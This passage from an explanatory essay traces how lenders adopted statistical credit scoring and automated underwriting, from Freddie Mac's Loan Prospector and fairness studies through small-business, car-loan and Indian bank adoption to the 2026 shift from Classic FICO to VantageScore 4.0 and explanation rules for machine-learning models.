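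Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also found that house prices in different counties moved together more closely if the counties' lenders shared Loan Prospector. The effect was small, with a one-standard-deviation increase in shared use raising the correlation by about one percentage point. Shared software matters because a single change reaches every lender that uses it, whereas thousands of underwriters would never have changed their judgment on the same day. In 2001 Freddie Mac adjusted Loan Prospector to accept more borrowers on the border between prime and subprime, and expected about 1.5 million people to benefit over five years. If many banks or hospitals come to rely on a few AI models, improvements and errors will both spread as quickly as changes to Loan Prospector did.

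### Were the systems fairer than underwriters?

By 2002 the agencies had to answer claims that their software hurt minority borrowers. Inside Mortgage Finance mentioned an investigation by the Department of Housing and Urban Development and reported new class-action lawsuits against both agencies. It said a study by Gates, Perry and Zorn might affect those suits. Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, so the company was supplying evidence in its own defense.

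Their study used the roughly 1,000 Affordable Gold loans on which Freddie Mac's one-page worksheet had outperformed its underwriters. They applied the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector to these loans and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. The first two columns below show their results as Foote and colleagues report them. The last column is calculated from the other two (1 − share accepted × delinquency rate).

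| Who judged the loans | Share of loans accepted | Delinquency rate of accepted loans (average of all loans = 1) | Share of all delinquent loans that they did not accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 | 46% |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 | 91% |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87.4% | 0.70 | 39% |

The underwriters did no better than chance at identifying loans that would become delinquent, since they declined 48% of all the loans and 46% of the delinquent ones. The 1995 version of the software was far more accurate. It accepted about 43% of the loans the underwriters declined (20.8% of the whole sample), and these went delinquent at about one-fifth of the average rate. The underwriters accepted another 27.5% of the sample that the software did not, and these loans went delinquent at 1.75 times the average rate.

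Gates and colleagues attribute the rise in acceptances by 2000 to greater accuracy and to Freddie Mac's growing confidence in the system. The table suggests that a greater willingness to take risks also played a part. Loans the 2000 version accepted had more than three times the delinquency rate of those the 1995 version accepted, though still a lower rate than the loans underwriters chose. Freddie Mac used its better predictions mostly to buy more loans rather than to cut its losses.

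The 2002 study, *Automated Underwriting*, found that the software predicted default better than underwriters did for both minority and other borrowers, and that acceptance rates rose with each version, especially for minority families. The 2003 paper repeated the analysis by income, applying each version to the same applications from 2002. The share of low- and moderate-income households accepted rose from about 52% under the 1995 version to 83% under the 2002 version, still below the 90% for higher-income households.

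This is good evidence that the software treated these borrowers better than the underwriters it replaced, but weaker evidence that it was fair. The comparison with underwriters had the same limits as the worksheet test, since it used one lender's loans and left out everyone that lender had turned away. The 2003 paper also showed that borrowers with worse scores defaulted more often in both income groups, but it divided each group into tenths separately. The result therefore shows that the system ranked people correctly within each group, but not whether a given score meant the same risk in both.

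Gates and colleagues also describe critics' other objections. A model that learns from past lending may repeat past inequality, and minority borrowers may be too rare in the data for it to judge them well. The systems could not score people without a credit history and overlooked evidence in their favor, such as years of rent paid on time. The agencies also kept the exact formulas secret. After complaints from borrowers and lenders, they published only limited information in 2000. Freddie Mac listed 14 factors and said the most important were the borrower's equity, the type of loan and credit scores.

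The largest official study of the question was the Federal Reserve's 2007 report to Congress, which examined credit scores in general rather than the agencies' software. Federal Reserve staff matched about 300,000 credit records with demographic data that lenders normally cannot see. They found that scores predicted repayment within every major group, and that Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than white and Asian people. When the staff rebuilt their own scoring model so that no item in the credit records could stand in for race, the scores barely changed. However, they found that the length of a credit history partly stood in for age, and that recent immigrants had lower scores than their repayment justified.

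The report answered the claim that scores were a disguised measure of race. It did not answer the critics' first objection, because a score can predict repayment accurately and still reflect unequal wages, wealth and past access to credit. It also provided little evidence about people with no credit record, because they had no scores to test. Under the effects test then in force, critics could still argue that a less harmful model would work as well.

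Later research supports the Federal Reserve's main finding for mortgages. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential application data, including recommendations from government automated underwriting systems. These systems do not consider race, but they approve minority applicants less often because those applicants tend to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the value of the home. Observable differences in risk explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals.

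People still made the final decision. Longhofer warned in *Mortgage Scoring and the Myth of Overrides* that lenders' subjective judgment in overriding the score may bring prejudice back into the process, intentionally or not. Under the agencies' systems, this risk was greatest for applicants who received a "caution," because an underwriter then had to decide whether to make an exception.

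## 1993 to 2015: the same method at different speeds in business loans, car loans, insurance and India

Mortgage lenders turned to scoring when two dominant buyers asked for it, so their history is a poor guide to how fast lenders move without that pressure. Small-business lenders, car lenders and Indian banks had no such buyer. They used much the same statistics as other lenders, but some adopted scoring within five years while others were still holding back after eight or ten. The differences in speed therefore probably come from the firms, their customers and the law.

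### Why business loans came late

Large US banks scored consumers for decades before they scored small businesses. Berger and Frame, two Federal Reserve economists, name two obstacles in *Small Business Credit Scoring and Credit Availability* (2005). Small firms varied so much that default was hard to predict, and banks underwrote business loans in too many different ways to pool their records easily.

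Analysts then found that the owner's personal credit record was a good predictor of whether a business would repay a very small loan. Owners often mix their own money with the firm's, and people who handle one well may handle the other well too. Fair Isaac built its first small-business model from more than 5,000 loan applications at 17 large banks and released it in 1995. The model combined the owner's credit record with a few facts about the firm.

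### Large banks

In January 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta telephoned the lead banks of 190 of the 200 largest US banking organizations. Of the 99 that answered, 62 used credit scoring for small-business loans. *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations* (Akhavein, Frame and White, 2001) traces adoption at 95 of these organizations. Nine had started scoring by the end of 1994, nine more started in 1995, and 28 started in 1996, the year after Fair Isaac's model went on sale. The timing suggests that banks had been waiting for a product, and 87% of the banks that used scoring relied on an outside vendor's model.

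Akhavein and colleagues then estimated what shortened the wait. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a bank that has not yet adopted is to do so in the coming year. It gives the time to adoption, T, as

ln(T) = constant + b1X1 + b2X2 + …

where each X is a feature of the bank. The coefficient on the logarithm of assets was −0.197, so a bank with twice the assets adopted about 13% sooner (1 − 2^−0.197). Banks in the New York Federal Reserve district adopted about 31% sooner, but there were only seven of them. Both estimates are statistically weak. Proximity to Fair Isaac's home in the San Francisco area made no measurable difference, and neither did a bank's profitability or its chief executive's education.

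In a second model, organizations with fewer separately chartered banks adopted earlier, and those with more branches probably did too. A group of several chartered banks tends to leave lending decisions to each bank, while a single bank with hundreds of branches can require every branch to use one system.

Only 42% of the large banks that used scoring let the score approve or refuse applications automatically, which is about 26% of all the banks that answered. All the banks that used scoring applied it to loans under $100,000, but only 21% applied it to loans between $250,000 and $1 million.

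The way a bank used its scores also affected its lending. *The Effect of Credit Scoring on Small-Business Lending* (Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley, 2001) found that small-business loans made up an 8.4% larger share of the portfolio at banks that scored them. According to later research that Berger and Frame review, the growth in loans under $100,000 took some time to appear and came mainly from banks that bought scores and used them to approve or reject loans automatically. Those banks rated their loans as riskier than other banks did, while banks that weighed the score alongside other information rated theirs as safer. Berger and Frame conclude that large banks lent more because scoring made each loan cheaper to process, not because it gave them more information about the borrower.

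### Community banks

Small banks were much less interested at first. In American Banker's *And The Survey Said*, an undated survey that Fair Isaac paid for, 76% of community banks had no plans to score business loans, compared with 26% of regional banks. Only 150 of about 500 bankers replied.

A better survey followed in late 2005. It covered 330 banks, 299 of them community banks with assets of $1 billion or less. Berger, Cowan and Frame (2009) report in *The Surprising Use of Credit Scoring in Small Business Lending* that 46% of the community banks used credit scores for business loans under $50,000. But 86% of those users looked only at the owner's consumer score. Only 20 of the 299 banks, or 7%, used a score designed for businesses, ten years after Fair Isaac began to sell one.

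Community banks also adopted scoring at a steady pace. Between 7 and 13 of the surveyed banks started each year from 1996 to 2005, with no rush like the one among large banks in 1996. The share of large organizations using scores rose from 9% at the end of 1994 to 63% in January 1998. On a logistic curve, that gives a rough estimate of r = 0.92, or just under five years to go from 10% to 90%. Among community banks with a known starting date, the share rose from 6% at the end of 1994 to 44% in late 2005, which gives r = 0.22, or about 20 years. Both estimates assume that adoption eventually reaches 100%, which is not certain for either group. The comparison also favors the community banks, because it counts any bank that looked up the owner's consumer score.

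Only 29 community banks let a score automatically accept or refuse even the smallest loans. They made up between a sixth and a fifth of the banks that used scores, depending on how one counts users, and about 10% of all the community banks surveyed. At most of the banks that used scores, the score was one more number for a loan officer to consider.

Community banks that scored applicants made about 9% more small loans by value than similar banks that did not, and their business loans did not go bad noticeably more often. The increase seems limited to banks that used consumer scores to supplement their officers' judgment. Among large banks, the ones that lent more were those that automated decisions. The difference may be because small banks receive too few applications to save much by automating, and their officers already know many of the customers.

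Economists commonly assumed that large banks had all adopted scoring by then. Berger, Cowan and Frame (2007) wrote in *The Adoption of Small Business Credit Scoring by Smaller and Smaller Banks* that virtually all large banks used small-business scoring. Their 2009 paper calls the evidence for this anecdotal. In its survey, 13 of the 31 banks with more than $1 billion in assets used no credit scores for business loans. Many of those 31 were probably smaller than the banks surveyed in 1998, but the last large banks to adopt scoring may still have taken longer than the fast early adoption suggested.

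### A car lender before and after scoring

Surveys show who adopted scoring but don't measure how much adopters gained from it. For *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) had data on every transaction at a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes and poor credit records. A typical car cost $8,000 to $9,000, the interest rate was close to 30%, and about 35% of loans defaulted within a year.

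Before June 2001 the company did not look at credit bureau records. Dealership staff asked applicants about their income and debts, and every buyer had to put down at least $600. Afterwards, the company's own algorithm scored each applicant. The score set the minimum down payment, which could reach $1,500 for the riskiest applicants, and limited the range of cars an applicant could finance. In the first year, borrowers in the safest third repaid in full 50% of the time, compared with 31% in the riskiest third.

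The researchers compared the calendar year 2000 with the year from July 2001. Profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged about $9,000, but it rose for different reasons at the two ends of the market:

| | Highest-risk applicants | Lowest-risk applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who bought a car | Fell from almost a quarter to less than half of that | Hardly changed |
| Main change in the loan | Larger down payment | Larger loan for a better car |
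| Increase in profit per loan | $1,205 | $1,059 |
| Change in profit per applicant | Slight fall | About +$600 |

Higher down payments screened out the weakest applicants, and the share of high-risk loans that defaulted fell from 70% to 62%. Profit per high-risk applicant still fell slightly before fixed costs, because the company lost some sales that had earned a little money. After subtracting the company's estimate of $1,000 in fixed costs for each loan, profit per high-risk applicant rose by $105. The company also used the score to lend more to the safest applicants, much as Freddie Mac had used its better predictions to buy more mortgages.

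A comparison of one firm before and after a change cannot rule out other causes. But the economy was worsening in 2001, which should have reduced profits. With adjustments for local unemployment and house prices, the estimated gains grow to $1,430 and $1,277 per loan. The company's marketing and sales incentives stayed the same, and every dealership became more profitable.

Gains this large make the delay more surprising, since finance companies had used scorecards since 1958 and a firm with defaults this high had more to gain than almost any other lender. Standard bureau scores were probably a poor fit because they separate good borrowers from bad ones, while this company needed to tell people with temporary problems from persistent defaulters. Its executives trace the idea to a senior manager with a quantitative background, hired in the late 1990s. Development and testing took several years.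 Headquarters then told every dealership to start using the scores on the same date in late June, so adoption within the firm was almost immediate.

In the 2009 version of the study, the large differences in profitability between dealerships hardly narrowed after scoring began. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, finds that scoring did narrow them. The two versions agree on the size of the profit gain, so that result is firmer than any conclusion about whether the score replaced local managers' knowledge.

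### Car insurance and state bans

Car insurers use credit records to predict claims and set premiums. In July 2007 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent Congress a study of these scores. According to the agency's press release, carried in beSpacific's *FTC Releases Report on Effects of Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the scores effectively predicted claims. Black and Hispanic people had lower scores as a group than non-Hispanic white and Asian people, so they probably paid relatively more because insurers used the scores. One of the five commissioners, Harbour, dissented from the report.

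Insurers had less reason than banks to resist the method. They had always priced policies by statistical category, so a credit score only added another category, whereas at banks it replaced a loan officer's judgment about a customer. The main obstacle was state regulation of premiums. A few US states, including California, Hawaii and Massachusetts, do not let car insurers use credit history. Such a ban sets the ceiling on adoption at zero in that state, even if the score predicts claims well. A forecaster who fitted one curve to the whole country would mistake the bans for slow adoption.

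### India: the same banks, fast and slow

In India, the same banks adopted scoring quickly for some customers and slowly for others. A law that took effect in December 2007 required banks to report their loans to credit bureaus but did not require them to check an applicant's score before lending. A check cost 15 to 30 cents, less than 0.04% of the average loan.

Mishra, Prabhala and Rajan (2019), in *The Relationship Dilemma*, studied a random 1% of the records at India's oldest credit bureau, which covered 255 million people. They compared state-owned banks, which made about 71% of India's loans by value, with private banks licensed after the country opened its economy in 1991. They left out gold-backed loans and loans the government requires banks to make to groups such as farmers.

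Both kinds of bank checked the bureau for more than 98% of applications from new customers in every year from 2006 to 2015, but they differed widely in how often they checked it for customers who had borrowed from them before. The table gives the share of applications from these existing customers that banks checked, in years ending in March. The third row covers 14 private banks that predate 1991 and that the government considered too small to nationalize.

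| | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New private banks | 19% | 80% | 74% | 80% | 90% |
| State-owned banks | 1% | 4% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Old private banks | 6% | 4% | 11% | 20% | 33% |

New private banks went from 19% to 80% in two years, while state-owned banks were still below half in 2015.

The split between new and existing customers is less reliable than the split between banks. In the year to March 2006, the data include 32,636 applications from existing customers of state-owned banks and only 702 from new ones, although a customer counted as existing only after an earlier loan in the same data. The study's default figures imply that state-owned banks did not check about 55% of their loans to new customers, but its count of checks implies about 6%. If the data misclassified some unchecked new customers as existing, state-owned banks treated the two groups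 more alike than the table suggests. The difference between the banks does not depend on this classification, because it also appears across all loans. In 2015, state-owned banks checked 12% of their loans and new private banks checked 67%.

Among state-owned banks' borrowers who had a score, 1.29% of those the bank had not checked fell 90 days behind within a year, compared with 0.51% of those it had checked. These banks did worse with checked existing customers (0.58%) than with checked new ones (0.44%), though they should have known the existing ones better. New private banks did better with existing customers than with new ones. Mishra and colleagues estimate that the default rate on state-owned banks' unchecked loans would have fallen from 1.29% to about 0.9% if these banks had copied the new private banks' checks and lending decisions, and to 0.57% if they had also matched the private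 banks' results after lending.

### Officers' discretion

Mishra and colleagues trace the delay to decisions made decades earlier. After India nationalized its largest banks in 1969, the government pushed banks to open branches in areas without them, at one point requiring four such branches for each new one in a busy city. Few rural customers had written records, and head offices could not easily communicate with distant branches, so it made sense to let local officers decide on loans. The banks licensed after 1991 opened mostly in cities, computerized early and never gave their officers as much freedom.

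A credit score takes away some of that freedom, because an officer who lends to someone with a very low score has to explain why. When a check on an existing customer returned a score, state-owned banks lent in 22% of cases and new private banks in 33%. When it returned no score, state-owned banks lent in 59% of cases and new private banks in 22%. An officer who never ordered the check had no low score to explain.

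Several other explanations fit the evidence less well:

- **State ownership.** The old private banks behaved like the state-owned ones, although private investors owned them. They were also much smaller, so size does not explain the delay either.
- **Dislike of new technology.** The same banks checked almost all new applicants, if the data classify customers correctly.
- **Missing data.** Among existing customers who had a score, state-owned banks still checked only 58%, against 97% at new private banks.
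- **Higher interest to cover the risk.** Banks set consumer loan rates centrally, so officers could decide whether to lend but had little say over the price.
- **Earlier checks.** Banks were more likely to check a customer whose previous loan they had checked, so officers were not relying on an old result.

Corruption is harder to rule out. State-owned and old private banks were 34 percentage points less likely than new private banks to check customers they had known for over a year, but only about 12 points less likely to check more recent ones. The researchers argue that an officer can soon tell whether a customer would report a request for a bribe, so a gap that grows with time more likely reflects loyalty to familiar customers than bribery. This is plausible, though a long acquaintance could also make bribery safer.

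The officers may have believed they knew better than the score. To test this, the researchers used the type of bank (state-owned or old private, rather than new private) to predict whether officers checked the score. Where officers could skip the check, loans were 1.4 percentage points more likely to go bad, compared with an average default rate of 1.2%. Predicting checks from each bank's rural focus instead gave similar results. The 1.4-point estimate assumes that a bank's type affects defaults only through the checks, but the older banks might also be worse at collecting debts, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The study also cannot separate the value of the score from the value of the extra care taken by a bank that asks for one.

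Scores can make staff more careful without replacing them. *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, by Paravisini and Schoar, reports a randomized trial at a small-business lender whose credit committees relied on personal knowledge of borrowers. With scores, the committees got more done, passed fewer cases up to managers and made more profitable loans. Their effort rose even when they only expected a score. The committees did not choose whether to receive the scores, whereas officers at the Indian state-owned banks could avoid them.

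### Causes of the difference in speed

Price cannot explain the slowest cases, because a credit check cost Indian banks almost nothing and community banks could buy an owner's consumer score cheaply. Some of the delay in US business lending was due to the lack of a suitable product, since large banks adopted scoring quickly once a vendor had pooled enough records to build a model. After that, speed depended mostly on who decided whether to use the score. At the car lender, headquarters decided for every dealership. In the older Indian banks, the decision was often left to the officer whose judgment the score would limit. A hospital may face the same problem if it buys an AI system and lets each doctor ignore it.

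Lenders have continued to differ in how much they automate. In a recent paper on automated credit decisions, Khoei reports that some lenders process a large share of applications automatically while others still rely mainly on people.

The table below gives speed as a share of firms for US banks and as a share of applications from existing customers for Indian banks. The drivers and brakes are the best-supported explanations, though those for community banks and insurers are partly inference.

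| Case | Years | Speed | Main driver | Main brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans, large US banks | 1994–1998 | 9% to 63% of firms in three years | A ready-made model that cut the cost of small loans | Lending decisions split among separate banks |
| Business loans, US community banks | 1994–2005 | 6% to 44% of firms in 11 years | Cheap consumer scores for owners | Few loans to automate and officers who knew their customers |
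| High-risk car loans, one US lender | Late 1990s–2001 | Several years to develop, then every dealership at once | Heavy defaults and an order from headquarters | No standard score suited to its customers |
| Car insurance, US | In use by 2007 | No yearly figures | Scores that predicted claims | State bans |
| India, new private banks | 2007–2009 | 19% to 80% of applications in two years | Central control and urban customers with records | Customers without a score |
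| India, state-owned banks | 2007–2015 | 1% to 48% of applications in eight years | Fewer defaults on checked loans | Officers' freedom to skip the check |

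## 2008 to 2026: machine-learning credit models and the slow replacement of the old score

The mortgage agencies made the FICO score the standard for home loans in the 1990s, then kept the same generation of it for about two decades. FICO released newer versions, and in 2006 the three national credit bureaus founded a rival, VantageScore. Software companies also began selling machine-learning models, which find patterns that a points system misses. But most of the mortgages the agencies bought in 2026 still carried the old score. Lenders were now replacing one statistical prediction with another, so underwriters' reluctance to give up their judgment explains little of the delay.

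### Why the old score stayed

In 2008 Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two main buyers of US mortgages, and that year FHFA took control of both as their conservator. From then on, one regulator could decide which credit scores the two companies would accept.

"Classic FICO" is the industry's name for the generation of FICO scores that the agencies kept using. FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) reports that they had used it for more than 12 years and accepted no other score.

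By then the score had uses beyond judging applicants. Each agency charged lenders an upfront fee from a grid based partly on credit score. Mortgage insurers also used credit scores to set premiums, so if the score changed they would have to rebuild their pricing models and file new rates with state insurance regulators. Lenders would have to revise their policies, and the firms that merge the three bureaus' files into one report would have to rewrite their software. FHFA's *Mortgage Industry Use of Credit Scores* (2024) shows the same number passing from the bureaus to lenders, insurers, the agencies and investors.

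The agencies pool the mortgages they buy and sell the pools as bonds. Investors depended on the score to predict how soon borrowers would pay off their loans, which partly determines a bond's value. Much of the trading happens before the buyer knows which loans a bond will contain. This works because investors regard the bonds as very similar, so FHFA had to consider whether a mixture of scores would make them harder to trade.

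Meanwhile, Fannie Mae had stopped using the score to predict default. Since 2000 its Desktop Underwriter has used the agency's own Fannie Score, according to Fannie Mae's *Historical Credit Score Files*. The Fannie Score predicts late payment on mortgages, while outside scores predict late payment on any kind of account. At a public meeting recorded by FHFA (2022), an official said that Desktop Underwriter used no outside credit score to assess risk and that Freddie Mac's system would soon do the same.

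This reduced the benefit of a better outside score. In 2015 and 2016 FHFA had the agencies compare Classic FICO with two newer models, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0. It concluded that switching would bring "only marginal benefits" because the agencies' own systems predicted default more precisely than any of the three scores alone.

The costs were more certain. In 2022 FHFA estimated that adopting one new score would cost lenders, vendors, mortgage insurers and the agencies $228 million to $350 million and take about 24 months. Accepting several scores would cost $374 million to a little over $600 million and take at least a year longer. Neither estimate includes investors' costs.

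These sums are small for such a large market. Fannie Mae's files of past scores cover 29.8 million loans it bought from April 2013 to September 2025, or about 2.4 million a year. The cost of one new score, spread over ten years of Fannie Mae's purchases alone, would be about $10 to $15 a loan.

The harder problem was that no firm could switch to a new score alone. A lender could not sell a loan with a new score until the agencies accepted that score, and an insurer had no reason to reprice its policies until lenders used it. In 2017, every kind of firm FHFA consulted wanted the two agencies to adopt the same change on the same timetable.

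### Twelve years to admit a second score

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative* (2026) dates the effort to replace Classic FICO from 2014. At the end of 2017, FHFA was still asking the public to comment on four options. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could require one new score, require two, let each lender choose a score and keep to it for a fixed period, or use a second score only for borrowers the first model could not score.

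New versions appeared faster than FHFA could assess them. VantageScore announced version 4.0 in 2017, while FHFA was still considering 3.0, and FHFA warned that adding 4.0 to its review could further delay a decision. FHFA never approved 3.0 or the other newer model it had tested.

In 2018 Congress passed a banking law whose section 310, known as the Credit Score Competition Act, lets the agencies require a credit score only if they have validated and approved the model that produces it. FHFA stopped its own review that July to write the necessary rule. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2019), sets out four stages. The agencies invite developers to apply, check that each application is complete, and test the score's accuracy on its own. In the last stage, they test the score inside their own systems and consider its effects on fair lending, competition and the rest of the industry.

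FHFA's earlier draft would have required developers to show that they had no common ownership with a company that controlled the consumer data behind their model. FHFA dropped this requirement, which would probably have excluded VantageScore because the three bureaus own it.

Classic FICO was the first model to pass, in November 2020. FHFA had expected this, and had conceded in the 2019 rule that approving a model already in use would not by itself achieve what Congress intended. On October 24, 2022, the agency announced the approval of two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Both use trended data, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time, and count rent payments when a bureau has a record of them.

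FHFA had expected the industry to need up to 24 months after an approval. VantageScore 4.0 took almost four years to reach all lenders, and FICO 10T should take almost six. The delay was partly because FHFA first chose an expensive option, under which lenders would have delivered both new scores with every loan. Investors also needed to see how the new models would have scored past loans. The agencies published this data for VantageScore 4.0 in July 2024 but did not agree on terms with FICO for the 10T data until December 2025. In January 2025, after complaints from the industry, FHFA abandoned its target of late 2025 without setting another.

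Six months later FHFA changed the plan to let lenders choose either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 for each loan, but not report both scores on the same loan. The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA) told its members that many questions remained before the agencies could accept loans under the new plan. The agencies began accepting them through a pilot that opened on May 1, 2026 and grew to 50 lenders.

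On September 4, FHFA director Bill Pulte ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to accept VantageScore 4.0 from every lender (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). Fannie Mae put the order into effect five days later (*VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability*, 2026). Lenders must still use Classic FICO for loans they underwrite by hand.

The schedule for FICO 10T is slower. FHFA's targets are for pilot lenders to deliver the first loans in December 2027 and for all lenders to be able to use the score in September 2028 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). FHFA expects to retire Classic FICO eventually but has set no date (FHFA, 2026, *Credit Scores*).

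Pulte presented the order as an attack on a monopoly, saying FICO had raised its price by 1,800% since 2020. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) gives FICO's October 2026 price as $10 for lenders in its preferred program. If Pulte meant a comparable price, the 2020 price was about 53 cents. The score is still a small part of the cost of a three-bureau report, for which some brokers said they paid over $200. But a supplier can raise its price steeply when every lender has to buy its product. FICO's shares fell about 20% on the day of the order.

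### What the 37% figure counts

The figures reported in 2026 for the use of VantageScore 4.0 measure different things. Bolivar reports Fannie Mae's figure of 37% for September. Finkelstein (2026), in *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag*, gives figures for two of the largest lenders. Rodriguez (2026), in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*, gives the most recent figure.

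| Date | VantageScore 4.0's share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| May to August 2026 | Over 9% | Mortgages that the two agencies turned into bonds |
| August 14, 2026 | Over 30% at each lender | Loans that United Wholesale Mortgage (UWM) and Rocket Mortgage sent to the agencies that day |
| September 2026 | 37% | Conventional applications created in Desktop Underwriter that included the score |
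| Late November 2026 | Over 20% | The market for turning mortgages into bonds |

A VantageScore included in a mortgage application may not affect the assessment of risk or the price of the loan. Desktop Underwriter assesses the borrower's credit with Fannie Mae's own score instead. Under the agencies' rules, a lender may obtain both a VantageScore and a FICO score through their systems but must choose one when it delivers the loan, so the VantageScore may not be the one that sets the price. Pennymac, another large lender, requires reports with both scores when it buys VantageScore loans from smaller lenders.

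VantageScore could therefore have priced at most 37% of those applications, and the true share was probably lower. Some applications also never become loans. The share of loans turned into bonds is a better measure of use, because a lender must say which score it used when it delivers a loan. The November figure suggests that about a fifth of the market had changed scores. In June, *Questions Remain About VantageScore 4.0 Adoption* (Hollier, 2026) gave an even looser count, reporting that lenders behind most conventional mortgages used VantageScore "in some fashion."

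Even a one-fifth share is fast adoption for VantageScore 4.0, which reached it about seven months after its pilot began. Loan Prospector handled 22% of Freddie Mac's purchases in 1997, two years after it went on sale. Lenders had less to change this time because they were ordering a different score through software they already had, and the two agencies had agreed on the rules.

Lenders also had a financial reason to switch. A UWM executive described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. The higher score qualifies them for a lower fee on the agencies' grid. Rocket said that borrowers who saved money with VantageScore saved an average of $1,600 at closing. Other borrowers score lower on VantageScore, and one loan originator said this is particularly true of those with long credit histories. Lenders can use Classic FICO for borrowers who score lower on VantageScore.

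In 2017 FHFA had warned that lenders might choose whichever score was higher. Suppose half of borrowers score 710 on the first score and 690 on the second, and the rest score the reverse. If lenders always deliver the higher score, every loan has a score of 710. The average rises from 700 to 710 although no borrower has become safer, and the agencies charge too little for the risk. FHFA proposed making each lender keep to one score for perhaps a year.

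The 2026 rules let lenders choose which score to use for each loan. At first the agencies protected themselves by making lenders subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. This correction was crude because the two models rank borrowers differently, so no fixed number of points converts one score into the other. On October 1 the agencies dropped the deduction and applied the same fees to both scores. FHFA says it will develop safeguards as needed. Until it does, part of the rise in VantageScore's share may come from lenders picking whichever score gives the lower fee, which they would do even if neither score were more accurate.

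Other firms moved more cautiously. In *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores*, Sinnock (2026) found in June that bond-market firms were comparing the new scores with Classic FICO and setting interim rating policies until they had more data. Fannie Mae (2026) had to change the files it publishes for investors who share its credit risk so that they could show either score from late October. Finkelstein (2026) reported in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* that the three largest lenders all offered VantageScore by early October.

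Melissa Cohn of William Raveis Mortgage was more doubtful, saying "until we're forced to use it, we will stick to the FICO model" (Once, 2026, *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*). None of the lenders she worked with that keep their own loans had shown interest.

The effect on access to credit is also uncertain. VantageScore can rate people with as little as one month of credit history, and by one estimate it covers 33 million more adults than Classic FICO or FICO 10T. But FHFA expected new scores to increase access to mortgages only slightly. The agencies' systems could already assess people without a score, and by 2022 they had received more than 45,000 applications from people with little or no credit history.

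### Machine-learning models and their gains

A scorecard adds up points, so a late payment lowers every applicant's score by the same amount. A machine-learning model can let one fact change the weight of another, for example by penalizing a late payment more heavily when the borrower's cards are near their limits. Two common kinds of model, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, do this by combining many decision trees, each of which sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions. An analyst can add such an interaction to a scorecard by hand, but has to think of it first.

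In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and two co-authors trained logistic regressions and a random forest on the same information about millions of US mortgages made from 2009 to 2013, then compared how well the models predicted default. The random forest did modestly better.

They then used the predictions to simulate a market in which lenders compete on interest rates. With the random forest, slightly more people got a loan, but rates varied more between borrowers. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit. The researchers found that most of the effect came from the model's ability to fit more complicated relationships between facts about borrowers and default, rather than from its working out their race from those facts. The simulation omits much of a real mortgage market, including the agencies' price grids, so it is better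 evidence about who would gain than about how much they would gain.

Gains are larger in tests that change the data as well as the method. In 2017 the CFPB gave the online lender Upstart a "no-action letter," a statement that it did not intend to take legal action over Upstart's model. In return, Upstart had to compare its lending with that of a traditional model. The CFPB reported in 2019 that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants and charged 16% lower interest rates on average. Upstart ran the comparison on its own applicants. Its model also used information that ordinary scorecards leave out, such as education and employment history, so the result cannot separate the effect of machine learning from that of the extra data.

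Together, these studies suggest that a lender with the usual credit bureau data gains little accuracy from a more complex model, and that new data may matter more. The agencies' tests of outside scores support this, since the agencies' own systems did better partly by using income and asset data that the scores lack.

No public register shows which lenders use machine learning to approve loans, and lenders have little reason to describe their models to competitors. It is also unclear what counts as using machine learning. VantageScore's developer says it used machine learning to help build version 4.0, so many mortgage lenders may have adopted a machine-learning product in 2026 just by switching to that score.

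### Giving reasons for a complex model's decision

Regulation B requires lenders to explain a refusal, whatever kind of model they use. Under the official interpretation, the reasons given must be the ones that led to the decision and must relate to factors the system actually scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A vague statement, such as that the applicant failed to reach the required score, is not enough.

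With a scorecard, the lender can see how many points an applicant lost on each answer. A machine-learning model has no list of points, so the lender needs another way to work out how much each fact contributed to the score. One widely used method, the Shapley value, starts from a reference applicant and changes the facts one at a time to match the real applicant. It averages each fact's effect on the score over every possible order of changes.

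Suppose high card balances alone would lower an applicant's score by 10 points and a late payment alone would lower it by 20, but the two together lower it by 50. High balances account for 10 points if they are counted first and 30 if they are counted second, an average of 20. The late payment accounts for 20 or 40, an average of 30. The averages add up to the full 50, and the late payment comes first in the notice because its average is larger.

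The answer depends on the reference applicant, as it does for a scorecard, and on the method, since the extra 20 points can be shared out in other ways. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, and Stanford researchers tested such methods on credit models of varying complexity. Their study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022, found that some tools could reliably identify the facts that drove a complex model's decisions. No tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how analysts used the tools.

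In 2022 the CFPB stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, not the statement, and it still applied in December 2026.

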